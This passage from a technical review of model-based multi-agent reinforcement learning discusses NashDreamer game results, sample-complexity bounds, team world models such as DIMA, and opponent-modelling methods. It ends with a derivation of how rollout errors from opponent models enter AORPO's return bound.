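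For the first 1,000 or 2,000 gradient steps, the policies learn only from real games while the model improves. After that, they learn from real and simulated games with equal weight. A shared value estimate uses both players' information states, but each policy uses only its own player's, so a player can act after training without seeing the opponent's cards.

Standard policy-gradient learning can cycle in such games, as each player adapts to the other's latest strategy. NashDreamer therefore uses methods designed for games. Regularised Nash Dynamics (RNaD) penalises each policy for deviating from a reference policy and periodically resets the reference to the current policy. Magnetic Mirror Descent (MMD) limits the size of each policy update and pulls the policy towards a fixed reference, here random play.

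Holeček and Lisý prove that exact RNaD inside a faithful, fixed model converges to a *Nash equilibrium* of the real game, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In practice, the model keeps changing while the policies train, and neural networks only approximate both.

### Results in games

The experiments compare each learning method with and without the forward model, using the same number of real games and 10 random seeds. They therefore do not show whether a joint-action model leads to better play than an own-action model. Only the Rock-Paper-Scissors test compares those two models, and it measures prediction rather than play.

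The table shows average exploitability after 30,000 training batches (lower is better). Exploitability is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý computed it exactly in the smaller games. In 13-card Goofspiel and in Battleship on a 5×5 board, they froze the policies, trained ten attackers against each player and took the strongest attacker's result. This gives a lower bound, since a better attacker might win more.

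| Game | RNaD alone | RNaD with model | MMD alone | MMD with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 0.356 | 0.168 | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Battleship, 5×5 | 1.155 | 1.169 | 1.022 | 0.817 |

In Goofspiel, adding the forward model halved RNaD's exploitability. The model-based version reached 0.250 after 20,000 batches, lower than the model-free version reached after 30,000. Individual runs varied a lot, but the gap between the two averages is more than three times its standard error. Reusing old games from a replay buffer did not give the same improvement, as RNaD with replay ended at 0.499. The forward model made no clear difference with MMD.

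When the two versions of RNaD played each other at Goofspiel, however, the model-based version won 49.7% of the time. This is compatible with its lower exploitability, because an ordinary opponent does not search for weaknesses as a trained attacker does. The lower exploitability would matter much more against an adversary that adapts than against a fixed pool of similar players.

Results on Battleship were mixed. The model helped MMD throughout training, but its early benefit to RNaD (1.199 against 1.416 at 10,000 batches) was gone by the end. In direct play, the model-based RNaD beat every other method, but its win rate against plain RNaD fell from 66.7% to 56.7% during training. By the end, it was also the second most exploitable of the five methods.

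In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the model-based version of RNaD reached the model-free version's final exploitability with about a quarter as many real games, and it outperformed RNaD with replay throughout training. In five-card Goofspiel, the model also reduced the number of real games needed, but a replay buffer reduced it by about as much.

These reductions apply only to real games. If simulated steps are also counted, the model-based runs used roughly ten times as many steps as model-free RNaD to reach a similar exploitability. The method therefore suits settings where real interaction is the main constraint, such as the cyber-defence exercises that Holeček and Lisý have in mind.

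In Leduc poker, NashDreamer with its default settings did worse than model-free learning. Its model did not distinguish the 30 equally likely opening deals (six possible cards for one player and five for the other). This happened because the training loss penalizes the gap between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's prediction of it. Even a perfect model incurs this penalty on random events, because it cannot predict their outcomes. For the deal, the penalty is $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$ before weighting. A model whose code ignores the deal avoids this penalty, but its predictions are vaguer.

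This failure is called *posterior collapse*, and Holeček and Lisý prove that it can be the best solution to the training problem. In their constructed example, with 101 equally likely outcomes, a faithful model has a loss of about 5.08 and a collapsed one at most 0.94. In Leduc, the penalty under default settings settled near 1.5, less than half of 3.4. About 43% of the probability that the model assigned at chance events went to situations that match no real outcome.

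Reducing the weights on the penalty brought performance back to about the level of RNaD with replay, although the model still sometimes predicted states in which both players held the same card. Removing the part of the penalty applied to the encoder gave the worst results late in training, because the codes then kept changing faster than the predictor could learn to predict them.

The fault lies in the dynamics term of the error bound and does not involve the opponent, and the proof applies equally to a single-agent Dreamer. Knowing the opponent's policy exactly would not correct a model that cannot simulate card deals. A model that takes only the agent's own action as input should be even more prone to collapse, because it must also treat the opponent's moves as chance events.

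### What joint actions cost

For a single agent, theory favours learning a model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based algorithms can attain the best possible sample efficiency under all three standard ways of collecting data, while many classical model-free methods, including standard forms of Q-learning, fall short in some regimes. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which complicates the comparison in multi-agent settings.

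Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, worked out the cost for two players. Their algorithm can ask a simulator for a random next state after any state and joint action. It queries every combination equally often, estimates $T$ by counting, and computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and with $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ actions for the two players, it finds policies from which neither player can gain more than about $\epsilon$ using

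$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{B}|}{(1-\gamma)^3 \epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The result requires a planning step whose policies change smoothly with small changes in the estimated values.

Whether this is the best possible depends on when the learner finds out the reward function. If the rewards arrive only after the sampling, Zhang, Kakade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor $|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{B}|$, because the rewards could favour any joint action and the learner must have tried them all. If the learner knows the rewards while it samples, the proven lower bound contains only $|\mathcal{A}| + |\mathcal{B}|$, because the learner can concentrate on the actions that matter. With ten actions each, the factors are 100 and 20. The extra samples give the learner a model that it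 can use to solve the game under a new reward function without collecting more data.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids having to represent every joint action by not learning a model. Each agent stores one value per state and no values for actions, so its table does not grow with the number of agents. In each state, it chooses actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which over repeated choices performs nearly as well as the best fixed choice, even when the payoffs keep changing. Each agent treats changes in the others' policies as changes in its own payoffs and does not need to observe their actions.

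In two-player zero-sum games with episodes of $H$ steps, V-learning finds an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium within $\tilde{O}(H^5 S A / \epsilon^2)$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the larger of the two players' action counts. With ten agents and ten actions each, the largest action count is still 10, while there are ten billion joint actions.

For two players, though, the model-based approach can have the smaller bound. The best model-based bound that Jin and colleagues cite for this setting is $\tilde{O}(H^3 S A_1 A_2 / \epsilon^2)$ episodes. If both players have $A$ actions, this is $A/H^2$ times the V-learning bound. With ten actions and 20-step episodes, it is 40 times smaller, ignoring hidden constants. As the number of agents grows, the exponential growth in joint actions eventually outweighs this advantage.

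*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) removed both disadvantages by choosing adaptively what to sample from a simulator. Its algorithm, Q-FTRL, needs $\tilde{O}(H^4 S (A_1 + A_2)/\epsilon^2)$ samples for two-player zero-sum games, which matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. Q-FTRL does not require an agent to observe its opponents' actions, so it resembles an own-action model with a constant supply of fresh data more than a joint-action model. It relies on the simulator to provide new samples against the latest policies on demand, which a learner in the real world cannot expect.

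With more than two players, or when the players' interests are not directly opposed, V-learning and Q-FTRL are instead guaranteed to find a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal and no player gains by committing to a different policy on its own. According to *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the number of samples needed to find a Nash equilibrium in such games still grows exponentially with the number of players.

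All these results are for tabular games, where the outcome of one joint action gives no information about any other. Real tasks usually have more structure. For example, a quadcopter's rotor thrust has much the same effect on a shared load whatever its partner does with its camera, and a neural network can learn this without trying every combination of actions. The exponential count is therefore a worst case, which practical systems try to avoid by exploiting the structure.

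### Cheaper models of a whole team

One way to reduce computation is to predict each agent's future separately while letting the predictions share information. MAMBA, which Vladimir Egorov and Alexei Shpilman published in 2022, does this by extending DreamerV2 to teams, with a communication module that links the agents. Deihim and colleagues say it performs well on a range of cooperative tasks, including some with many agents, but needs a great deal of computation as the team grows.

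MARIE (2024) replaces MAMBA's recurrent network with a Transformer. All agents share a single model of local dynamics, which predicts one agent's future at a time. Before each prediction, another network summarizes information about the whole team from that agent's viewpoint and adds the summary to the model's input. The local model therefore never processes the full joint action, although the computation needed for the summary still grows with the number of agents. According to Deihim and colleagues, MARIE uses far less memory than MAMBA and performs slightly better in StarCraft battles.

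Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* that this structure does not match the problem. The environment has one global state that responds to all agents' actions at once, and training does not directly supervise what a communication or summary module passes on. Their model, DIMA, predicts the global state but takes in the actions one at a time.

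DIMA is a diffusion model, a network that generates an output by removing random noise in steps. Each denoising step uses the current state and one agent's action. The next state is very uncertain before any actions are known, and each action reduces that uncertainty, just as each denoising step reduces the noise. If every agent has $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, each step has to handle $|\mathcal{A}|$ possibilities, whereas a model that takes the whole joint action must handle $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ for $n$ agents. The modelling difficulty therefore grows linearly with the number of agents.

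During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a recorded next state and picks an agent at random. The network learns to recover the clean state from the noisy one, the current state and that agent's action. Because the agent is picked at random, the order in which the actions enter should not affect the result. In a test with ascending, descending and random orders, the predicted motion stayed consistent for at least ten steps.

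The scheme assumes that the transition can be broken down into one-agent steps. At the noisiest step, the model has only one agent's action, so its best prediction is an average over what the other agents did in the training data, which is also what an own-action model learns. Later steps correct this as they add more agents' actions, but some influence of outdated policies could remain. DIMA still uses the full joint action in the separate network that predicts rewards and the end of an episode.

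Zhang, Li and colleagues tested DIMA with four seeds on simulated robots whose joints they divided among two to six agents, and on tasks for a pair of robotic hands, such as opening a door or a bottle. It learned faster and reached higher final returns than MAMBA, MARIE and three model-free methods, though MARIE ran out of memory on the hand tasks. When they replaced the one-agent steps with a version that takes all the actions at once, the average return was about the same, but final performance varied more. With teams this small, the one-at-a-time scheme therefore explains little of DIMA's lead, which probably comes more from the diffusion model and the global state. The scheme's main benefit should appear with larger teams, but they expect difficulties with hundreds of agents and suggest grouping them.

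### Video models with several players

In 2026, several groups built joint-action models that generate video. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn et al., 2026) models Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. The 5-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,000 hours of matches between bots, with every player's controls recorded. Given the controls of four players, it generates all four views at 20 frames per second. The quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period measured. Other 2026 models cover grid worlds with up to seven agents, Minecraft, and levels of the shooter *Doom*.

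The Rocket League model clearly outperformed single-player versions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra views and controls, which reduce uncertainty about the future. Their explanation fits the error split, since a single-player model must guess what the other three drivers will do. But the comparison adds the other players' views and controls together, so it does not isolate the value of knowing their actions. Starting from a trained single-player model also worked better than training on multiplayer data from scratch, which suggests that much of the learned physics carries over.

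Such a model may credit a movement to the wrong player, ignore one player's controls, or mix up the effects of several players' controls. Hu and colleagues found that the model produced plausible images early in training and spent most of the remaining time learning which action causes what.

A model of this kind simulates only how the world responds to the players' actions, so it needs all four players' control inputs at every step. People can supply these in a live demonstration, but an agent that practises alone needs a policy or an opponent model for each of the other three players.

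## How a model of another agent is learned

An agent that cannot access the other agents' policies has to learn a model of them from experience. The model can predict another agent's next action, which can be used directly in a rollout. Many methods instead predict something else, such as the other agent's goal, and give this prediction to the learner's policy as an extra input.

### Fitting observed actions

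Suppose the learner has recorded $N$ pairs of a state $s_n$ and the action $a_n$ that agent $j$ took there. Maximum likelihood picks the opponent model that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \hat{\pi}_j(a_n \mid s_n).$$

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the paper that introduced MADDPG, subtracts a multiple of the model's entropy from this loss. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, so the extra term discourages overconfident predictions. Each agent updates its model with one gradient step on the newest samples before it updates its value estimates. The model takes the other agent's observation as input, so training requires access to that agent's observations and actions.

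Even a perfect model has a loss above zero if the opponent acts at random. For the robot at the doorway that yields 40% of the time, a perfect model has a loss of 0.67, and a model that still predicts a 90% chance of yielding has a loss of 1.42. For a robot that yields 90% of the time, a perfect model has a loss of 0.33. A falling loss may therefore mean only that the opponent has become more predictable.

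With few states and actions, the learner can model an opponent by counting its actions. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the standard method: give every action a small starting count, add one whenever the opponent plays it, and divide by the total count. With two actions and starting counts of 1, three yields in four encounters give an estimated yield probability of 4/6, or about 67%, instead of 75%. The starting counts also give actions not yet observed a nonzero probability.

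How many observations the learner needs depends on the number of actions. With $k$ actions and $n$ observations in one state, the expected total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}.$$

Reducing this limit to 0.1 takes 25 observations for two actions and 225 for ten. A decision may need more precision. In the doorway example, if the robot yields 40% of the time, the chance that the observed encounters wrongly favour "go" is one in eight after 20 encounters, 6% after 50 and less than 2% after 100.

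These figures apply to each state separately. A neural network needs less data because it generalises across similar states, but it can also fail to distinguish states in which the opponent behaves differently.

### Features of an opponent

Some early work with deep networks modeled opponents without having to predict their actions. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced DRON, in which one part of the network compresses facts about the opponent, such as how often it has made each kind of move, into a hidden vector. The rest of the network uses that vector to estimate the value of the learner's actions. One version joins the vector to the description of the state. Another, a "mixture of experts", computes several sets of action values and uses the vector to weight them. Predicting the opponent's action is an optional extra task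 that helps train the vector.

He et al. tested DRON at football on a 6×9 grid, against an opponent that chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. A DQN agent that treated the opponent as part of the environment earned an average reward of 0.616. The joined version of DRON earned 0.660 and the mixture version 0.675. With action prediction added, they earned 0.672 and 0.664 respectively, so most of the gain over DQN did not depend on predicting actions. Nearly all of the gain came in games against the attacker, where DRON scored about 0.87 and DQN 0.81. An agent trained only against the attacker scored 0.90.

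The model in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018) predicts agents' actions, not the next state, despite its name. It represents the scene as a graph whose nodes are agents and objects, with a link from every object and agent to each agent. A small network computes a message along each link, each agent's node adds up its incoming messages, and a recurrent layer carries the result from step to step. The model outputs a probability for each possible next action of each agent.

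They trained the model on 500,000 recorded episodes by minimising the same kind of loss, then counted how many steps it could predict before its first mistake about any agent. One test game was Stag Hunt, where an agent can pick apples alone but needs a partner to capture a stag, which is worth more. Models without links predicted worst overall, but they also lacked the connections between agents and objects, so this result does not isolate the value of linking agents to one another. The messages between agents give better evidence, because the message between two teammates was stronger just before they captured a stag than just after, and apples had no such effect.

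Tacchetti and colleagues then gave a learning agent its own model of its teammates, which trained alongside the policy. The agent received the model's predictions as extra image layers showing where the teammates would probably be next. In Stag Hunt, with expert teammates that no longer learned, the agent reached a score of 25 after about 600,000 steps, compared with a million without the model. With four players, it took about 500,000 steps, compared with a million. The agent could already see the whole game, so the model only put information it already had into a more convenient form.

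### When the others' actions are out of sight

Learning to predict another agent's actions requires a record of those actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, found relatively little work on learning other agents' behaviour from partial observations, most of it on games such as poker.

LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) proposed in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the hidden information during training only. A recurrent encoder turns the learner's own observations and past actions into an embedding $z_t$, a short vector of numbers. From that vector, a decoder tries to reconstruct what the other agents observed and did:

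$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^{o}(z_t) - o^{-1}_t\big)^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a^{-1}_t \mid z_t)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the episode length, $o^{-1}_t$ and $a^{-1}_t$ are the other agents' observations and actions, and $f^o$ and $f^\pi$ are the decoder's two outputs. After training, the agent keeps only the encoder.

In one of the three tasks that Papoudakis and colleagues tested, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. The learner sends messages and watches how its partner reacts. After ten steps, both the partner's action and the learner's own colour could be predicted from the learner's embedding with more than 90% accuracy. In all three tasks, the learner's returns were closer to those of an agent that saw everything its partners saw and did than to those of an agent without an opponent model. A variant that reconstructed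 the learner's own next observation and action had the lowest returns of any variant tested. Own-action models train on a similar signal, so this suggests that such a signal alone gives the learner little information about its partner.

LIAM works only if the other agents' actions affect what the learner observes. Otherwise the embedding represents an average of their possible behaviour. The experiments used ten fixed partner policies per task, so they do not show how LIAM performs with partners that are learning.

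### From actions to intentions

An agent's goal can explain its behaviour in places where the learner has no records of its actions. In *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a model fitted to an agent's recorded actions failed to steer around walls, while a model that inferred where the agent was heading reconstructed its behaviour much better.

The inference can use Bayes' rule. Suppose a foraging robot's partner is equally likely to be heading for item A or item B. It steps towards A with probability 0.8 if A is its goal and 0.3 if B is. After three steps towards A, the probability that A is the goal is

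$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.95.$$

A learner that infers its partner's goal can predict the rest of the partner's route, not just the next step. To do this, it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the partner pursues each one. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the learner's own policy as this model, and infers which goal would have made the learner behave as its partner did. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) describes how to train without goal labels by labeling each record with what the opponent went on to do.

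If both items lie in the same direction, the partner's steps don't show which one it wants. The system in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) deals with this by steering the interaction towards states where a person's behaviour reveals the most about their goal.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object more broadly to methods that decide in advance what best represents an opponent's intention. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the opponent's next action is all that matters, but in chess a player must also foresee later positions. Their method, MIX, trains four encoders on the learner's own observations and actions. Each learns to predict a different target:

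- the opponents' next actions;
- the opponents' current observations;
- the state one or two steps ahead;
- the learner's own total reward over the next few steps.

The first three encoders use squared prediction error as their loss. The reward encoder uses a contrastive loss, which trains each embedding to match its own future reward rather than those of the other examples in the batch. A gating layer then weights the four embeddings and passes the mixture to the policy. The gate is trained with the policy, so it learns to favour the embeddings that help the learner earn reward.

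MIX matched or beat earlier opponent-modelling methods in nearly every test. It tied with LIAM for best in simplified poker and was clearly best in a football game with six opponents, over 20 seeds. When the policy used one encoder at a time, the action encoder generally did poorly but was competitive in football. The reward encoder did well in predator-prey and foraging tasks but struggled in poker, where the observation encoder was best. Each encoder did poorly in at least one game, which supports the claim that no single target suits all games.

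These results are weaker evidence about intentions themselves. All the football opponents followed the same built-in program, so MIX's lead there cannot come from telling different opponents apart. The learner's future rewards also depend on its own policy, so this target shifts as the learner improves. Because MIX discards its decoders after training, it gives the policy useful information but does not supply moves for a rollout.

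### Predicting only the others' influence

Sometimes the learner can do without the other agents' actions altogether. A program that controls the traffic lights at one junction is affected by every other junction in the city, but only through the cars that arrive on its own incoming lanes. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling developed this idea into *influence-based abstraction* in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019). The learner simulates only its local state $x$ and predicts the *influence sources* $u$, the few outside variables that affect $x$ directly:

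$$P(x' \mid l, a_i) = \sum_{u} \dot{T}(x' \mid x, u, a_i)\, I(u \mid l).$$

$\dot{T}$ is the local transition function, and $I$ is the probability of each influence given $l$, the history of local states and the learner's actions. The formula has the same form as the joint-action forecast, with $u$ in place of the others' actions. If $I$ is exact, the learner loses no performance by ignoring the rest of the system. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) bounds the loss when $I$ is approximate.

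Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, trained a network to predict $u$ from data generated by a full simulator. They tested it at one junction in a grid of 25 and with one robot among 36 in a warehouse, where the influence sources were the positions of four neighbouring robots. In both cases, an agent trained in the small simulator performed as well as one trained in the full simulator and took about a third of the time to train. With an untrained predictor, the traffic agent did much worse, but the warehouse robot still learned a reasonable strategy. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) uses the same combination of small simulator and learned predictor for search at decision time.

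The predictor can learn correlations that hold only under the policy that collected the data. For example, green lights may coincide with arriving cars under that policy but not after the agent changes it. Suau and colleagues therefore left the state of the lights out of the predictor's input. Their method also requires a designer who knows the influence sources and has an accurate local simulator. It suits traffic and warehouses, where agents affect one another through few influence sources. In football, these sources would include most of what the other players do.

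### Teammates inside a world model

*Dreaming Of Others* proposes to learn the opponent model as part of the forward model. The teammate's half of the compressed state, $z^{\text{team}}$, has its own loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[-\sum_a \pi^j_t(a) \log \hat{\pi}^j_t(a)\Big] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^{\text{team}}_t \mid h_t)\,\big\|\,p(z^{\text{team}}_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the teammate's action. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the inferred teammate state close to what the model would have predicted one step earlier. Here $h$ is the model's memory and $\alpha$ is a weight. During a rollout, the program samples different teammate states, so the policy trains with a variety of partners. The next transition then depends on both the teammate's action and the learner's.

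The proposal reports no experiments. The planned tests emphasize unfamiliar partners and would take place in particle worlds, the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, and Melting Pot, a collection of social scenarios.

Two features of the design could cause problems. The decoder that reconstructs the learner's observation reads only the environment's half of the state. If the teammate is visible, that half must also encode the teammate's position, so the two halves may not separate cleanly. The second term of the loss is the kind of penalty that led NashDreamer's model to ignore card deals, and it might lead this model to ignore whatever is hard to predict about a teammate.

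### Falling behind a learning opponent

When the opponent is also learning, more data can make the estimate worse. Suppose the robot at the doorway gradually reduces its yielding rate from 90% to 40% over 250 encounters, or by 0.2 percentage points each time. An estimate from the last $n$ encounters then reflects the robot's yielding rate about $n/2$ encounters ago.

| Encounters counted | Error from lag | Typical random error |
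|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 200 | 20 points | 3 points |

The combined error is smallest with a window of about 50 encounters. If the robot changed ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 230. A learner rarely knows the rate of change in advance, and it cannot remove the lag entirely unless it predicts how the opponent will learn.

As with own-action models, lag does not always harm the learner. In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) gave every agent its own local simulator and trained all the agents at once. Training 100 traffic junctions this way took less than six hours, against more than ten days in the full simulator. Each local simulator used an influence predictor, which described the other agents' old policies until it was retrained.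 With 25 junctions, the predictors needed retraining at least every million steps. With 25 warehouse robots, training the predictors once at the start was enough for all four million steps, and retraining them every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse. Suau and colleagues suggest that frequent updates make agents adapt to one another's temporary mistakes and exploratory moves.

They also prove that an outdated predictor leads to the same best policy as an accurate one if the gap in value between the best and second-best actions is more than twice the error in the values. At the doorway, a predicted yielding rate of 90% makes the value of "go" 0.8 higher than that of "wait", so the guarantee holds as long as the true rate is above 70%. Going remains the right choice down to 50%.

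### Opponents who move together

Separate models of two agents can each be accurate and still give a wrong joint prediction. If two defenders always shift to the same side, left half the time and right half the time, separate models of them will together assign half of the probability to the defenders moving to opposite sides, which never happens. An attacker that runs up the middle whenever the defenders separate would expect a gap in half of its simulated attacks but never find one in a real match.

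If the defenders follow a signal that the learner can see, adding the signal to the models' input solves the problem. Otherwise the learner can predict one defender first and then the other given the first one's move:

$$\hat{\pi}(a_1, a_2 \mid s) = \hat{\pi}_1(a_1 \mid s)\, \hat{\pi}_2(a_2 \mid s, a_1).$$

The graph network of Tacchetti and colleagues lets every agent's situation inform every prediction, but it still produces a separate prediction for each agent.

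The learner's own uncertainty can also make its predictions of two rivals' moves correlated, even if the rivals choose independently. Both may come from one team that trains its players to be either aggressive or cautious. If the learner does not know which, seeing one attack should make it expect an attack from the other. Ganzfried notes that a model averaged over several possible opponents must therefore keep their joint distribution.

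### Hidden cards

Counting fails when the learner does not know the opponent's situation. In Kuhn poker, two players each receive one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack, and can bet once. If a player folds, neither sees the other's card. Say the learner bets 100 times with the king, and the opponent calls 25 times with the queen, calls five times with the jack and folds 70 times. If the learner counted only the hands where the cards were revealed, it would conclude that the opponent always calls.

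A popular alternative, Bayesian Best Response, draws a small set of candidate strategies before play begins. It updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule and takes the weighted average as the opponent model. Ganzfried proves that this method is not *consistent*, meaning that its model need not approach the opponent's true strategy even after unlimited play against a fixed opponent. The reason is easiest to see in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Let the opponent play each move a third of the time, and let the candidates be:

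| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

An equal mixture of the three candidates would match the opponent exactly. But Bayes' rule concentrates probability on the single candidate that best explains the record, and with enough rounds the probability of A approaches 1. The learner then expects to win 0.2 per round by playing Scissors, which actually earns nothing on average.

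Ganzfried's algorithm searches all possible strategies instead of a sample. It maximises

$$\sum_r (\alpha_r - 1)\log y_r + \sum_t \log \sum_{r \in o_t} q_r\, y_r,$$

where $y_r$ is the probability that the opponent's strategy gives to the sequence of moves $r$, and $\alpha_r$ plays the role of a starting count. The set $o_t$ contains every sequence that fits what the learner saw in hand $t$, and $q_r$ is the relative chance of the cards in each case. A fold after the learner bets with the king thus counts as half a queen and half a jack before the algorithm weighs the evidence. For the 100 bets above, with all the $\alpha_r$ set to 1, the answer is that the opponent calls 50% of the time with the queen and 10% with the jack. The function has no misleading local peaks, so a standard climbing method finds the maximum.

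This estimate converges to the true strategy only if the learner keeps collecting informative observations. For example, a player who never bets never learns how often the opponent calls, and the best response to the current model may be never to bet with some cards.

Against 100 randomly generated opponents, over 3,000 hands each, the algorithm's average winnings reached 0.573 per hand, compared with 0.557 for Bayesian Best Response with ten candidates and a possible maximum of 0.576. Inconsistency therefore lost about 3% of the available winnings in this very small game. Both methods won more than three times as much as the best equilibrium strategy, which won 0.173, but the opponents never changed how they played.

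## How errors about other agents grow over a simulated rollout

An opponent model that gets most moves right can still produce a poor rollout. If the model of one agent predicts the wrong move 5% of the time, a ten-step rollout contains at least one wrong move about 40% of the time. With three such agents, the figure is about 79%. A wrong move also changes the simulated state, and every later prediction starts from that state. When a simulated foraging robot turns left where the real one would have turned right, even accurate models of the other robots predict responses to a robot in the wrong place.

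Forward models compound their errors even with no other agent present. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and the dynamics multiply any existing difference between two states by at most $L$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

which grows at the rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for long rollouts. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 10$, the error can reach 0.26 if $L = 1.2$ but only 0.045 if $L = 0.8$. The tests of world models in *SmallWorlds* (2025) include a case of shrinking error, a spinning object that probably becomes easier to predict as it comes to rest. One model in those tests had a low error over short horizons and an exponentially growing one over long horizons, so accuracy at one step is a poor guide to accuracy at twenty. Other agents tend to push $L$ up, because a small difference in position can decide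 whether a defender goes left or right.

The growth of rollout error also depends on the model's design and training data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tested single-agent models with and without layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a network's internal values. Without it, rollout error exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups, and adding it prevented the explosion. Models trained on narrower data tended to explode sooner. This suggests that opponent models may be vulnerable, since a learner has usually seen each opponent in only a small part of the state space.

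### Environment steps and queries

Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollout Policy Optimization (AORPO), developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses opponent models inside a Dyna-style simulator. Zhang and colleagues measure both opponent sample complexity and *dynamics sample complexity*, the number of steps the group takes in the real environment. *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), two of whom helped develop AORPO, defines the opponent count to include the actions the learner sees during real steps as well as those it requests.

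With four agents, one real step uses one dynamics sample and three opponent samples. A ten-step rollout in a learned dynamics model uses no dynamics samples but needs 30 opponent actions. The learner can get these by querying the real agents 30 times, which introduces no opponent error, or by using opponent models, which requires no queries but introduces error at every step. AORPO combines the two methods.

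### The bound on return

The rollouts are *branched*, an idea that Zhang and colleagues took from the single-agent method in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). A branched rollout begins at a state from the record of real play, not at the start of the task, and runs for only $k$ steps. Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues limits the difference between $\eta_i$, agent $i$'s return in the real environment, and $\eta_i^{\text{branch}}$, its return when such rollouts replace part of real play:

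$$\big|\eta_i - \eta_i^{\text{branch}}\big| \le 2 r_{\max}\Big[k\,\epsilon'_m + (k+1)\sum_{j \neq i}\epsilon^j_{\hat\pi} + \gamma^{k+1}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\Big(\epsilon^i_\pi + \sum_{j \neq i}\epsilon^j_\pi\Big)\Big].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. All the errors are total variation distances:

- $\epsilon'_m$ is the expected error of the dynamics model at the worst time step, under the agents' current policies.
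- $\epsilon^j_{\hat\pi}$ is the distance between agent $j$'s real policy and the learner's model of it, in the state where they differ most.
- $\epsilon^i_\pi$ and $\epsilon^j_\pi$ measure how far each agent's current policy has moved from the policies that collected the data.

The possible error in the simulated return grows with the length of the rollout times the errors of the models, and with the age of the states from which the rollouts start.

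Each simulated step widens the gap between the simulated and real state distributions by at most the dynamics error plus the policy errors of all the agents, so after $t$ steps the gap is at most $t$ times that sum. Choosing actions in the last state adds the policy errors once more, which is why the dynamics error has the factor $k$ and the opponent errors have $k+1$. The policy errors are summed over agents because a wrong move by any one of them is enough to change the joint action. Doubling the rollout length roughly doubles the opponent-error term, and so does doubling the number of equally badly modelled opponents.

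The last term works in the opposite direction. Old policies produced the states in the record, and a longer rollout under current policies moves further away from them. Extending a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps therefore lowers the bound only if

$$\epsilon'_m + \sum_{j \neq i}\epsilon^j_{\hat\pi} < \gamma^{k+1}(2-\gamma)\Big(\epsilon^i_\pi + \sum_{j \neq i}\epsilon^j_\pi\Big).$$

Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$, which makes the factor in front of the bracket about 1 for the first simulated step and 0.63 for the tenth. So, by this bound, simulation helps when the models describe the agents' current behaviour better than the old data do, and the models must be more accurate for each further step.

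### What the bound assumes, and how loose it is

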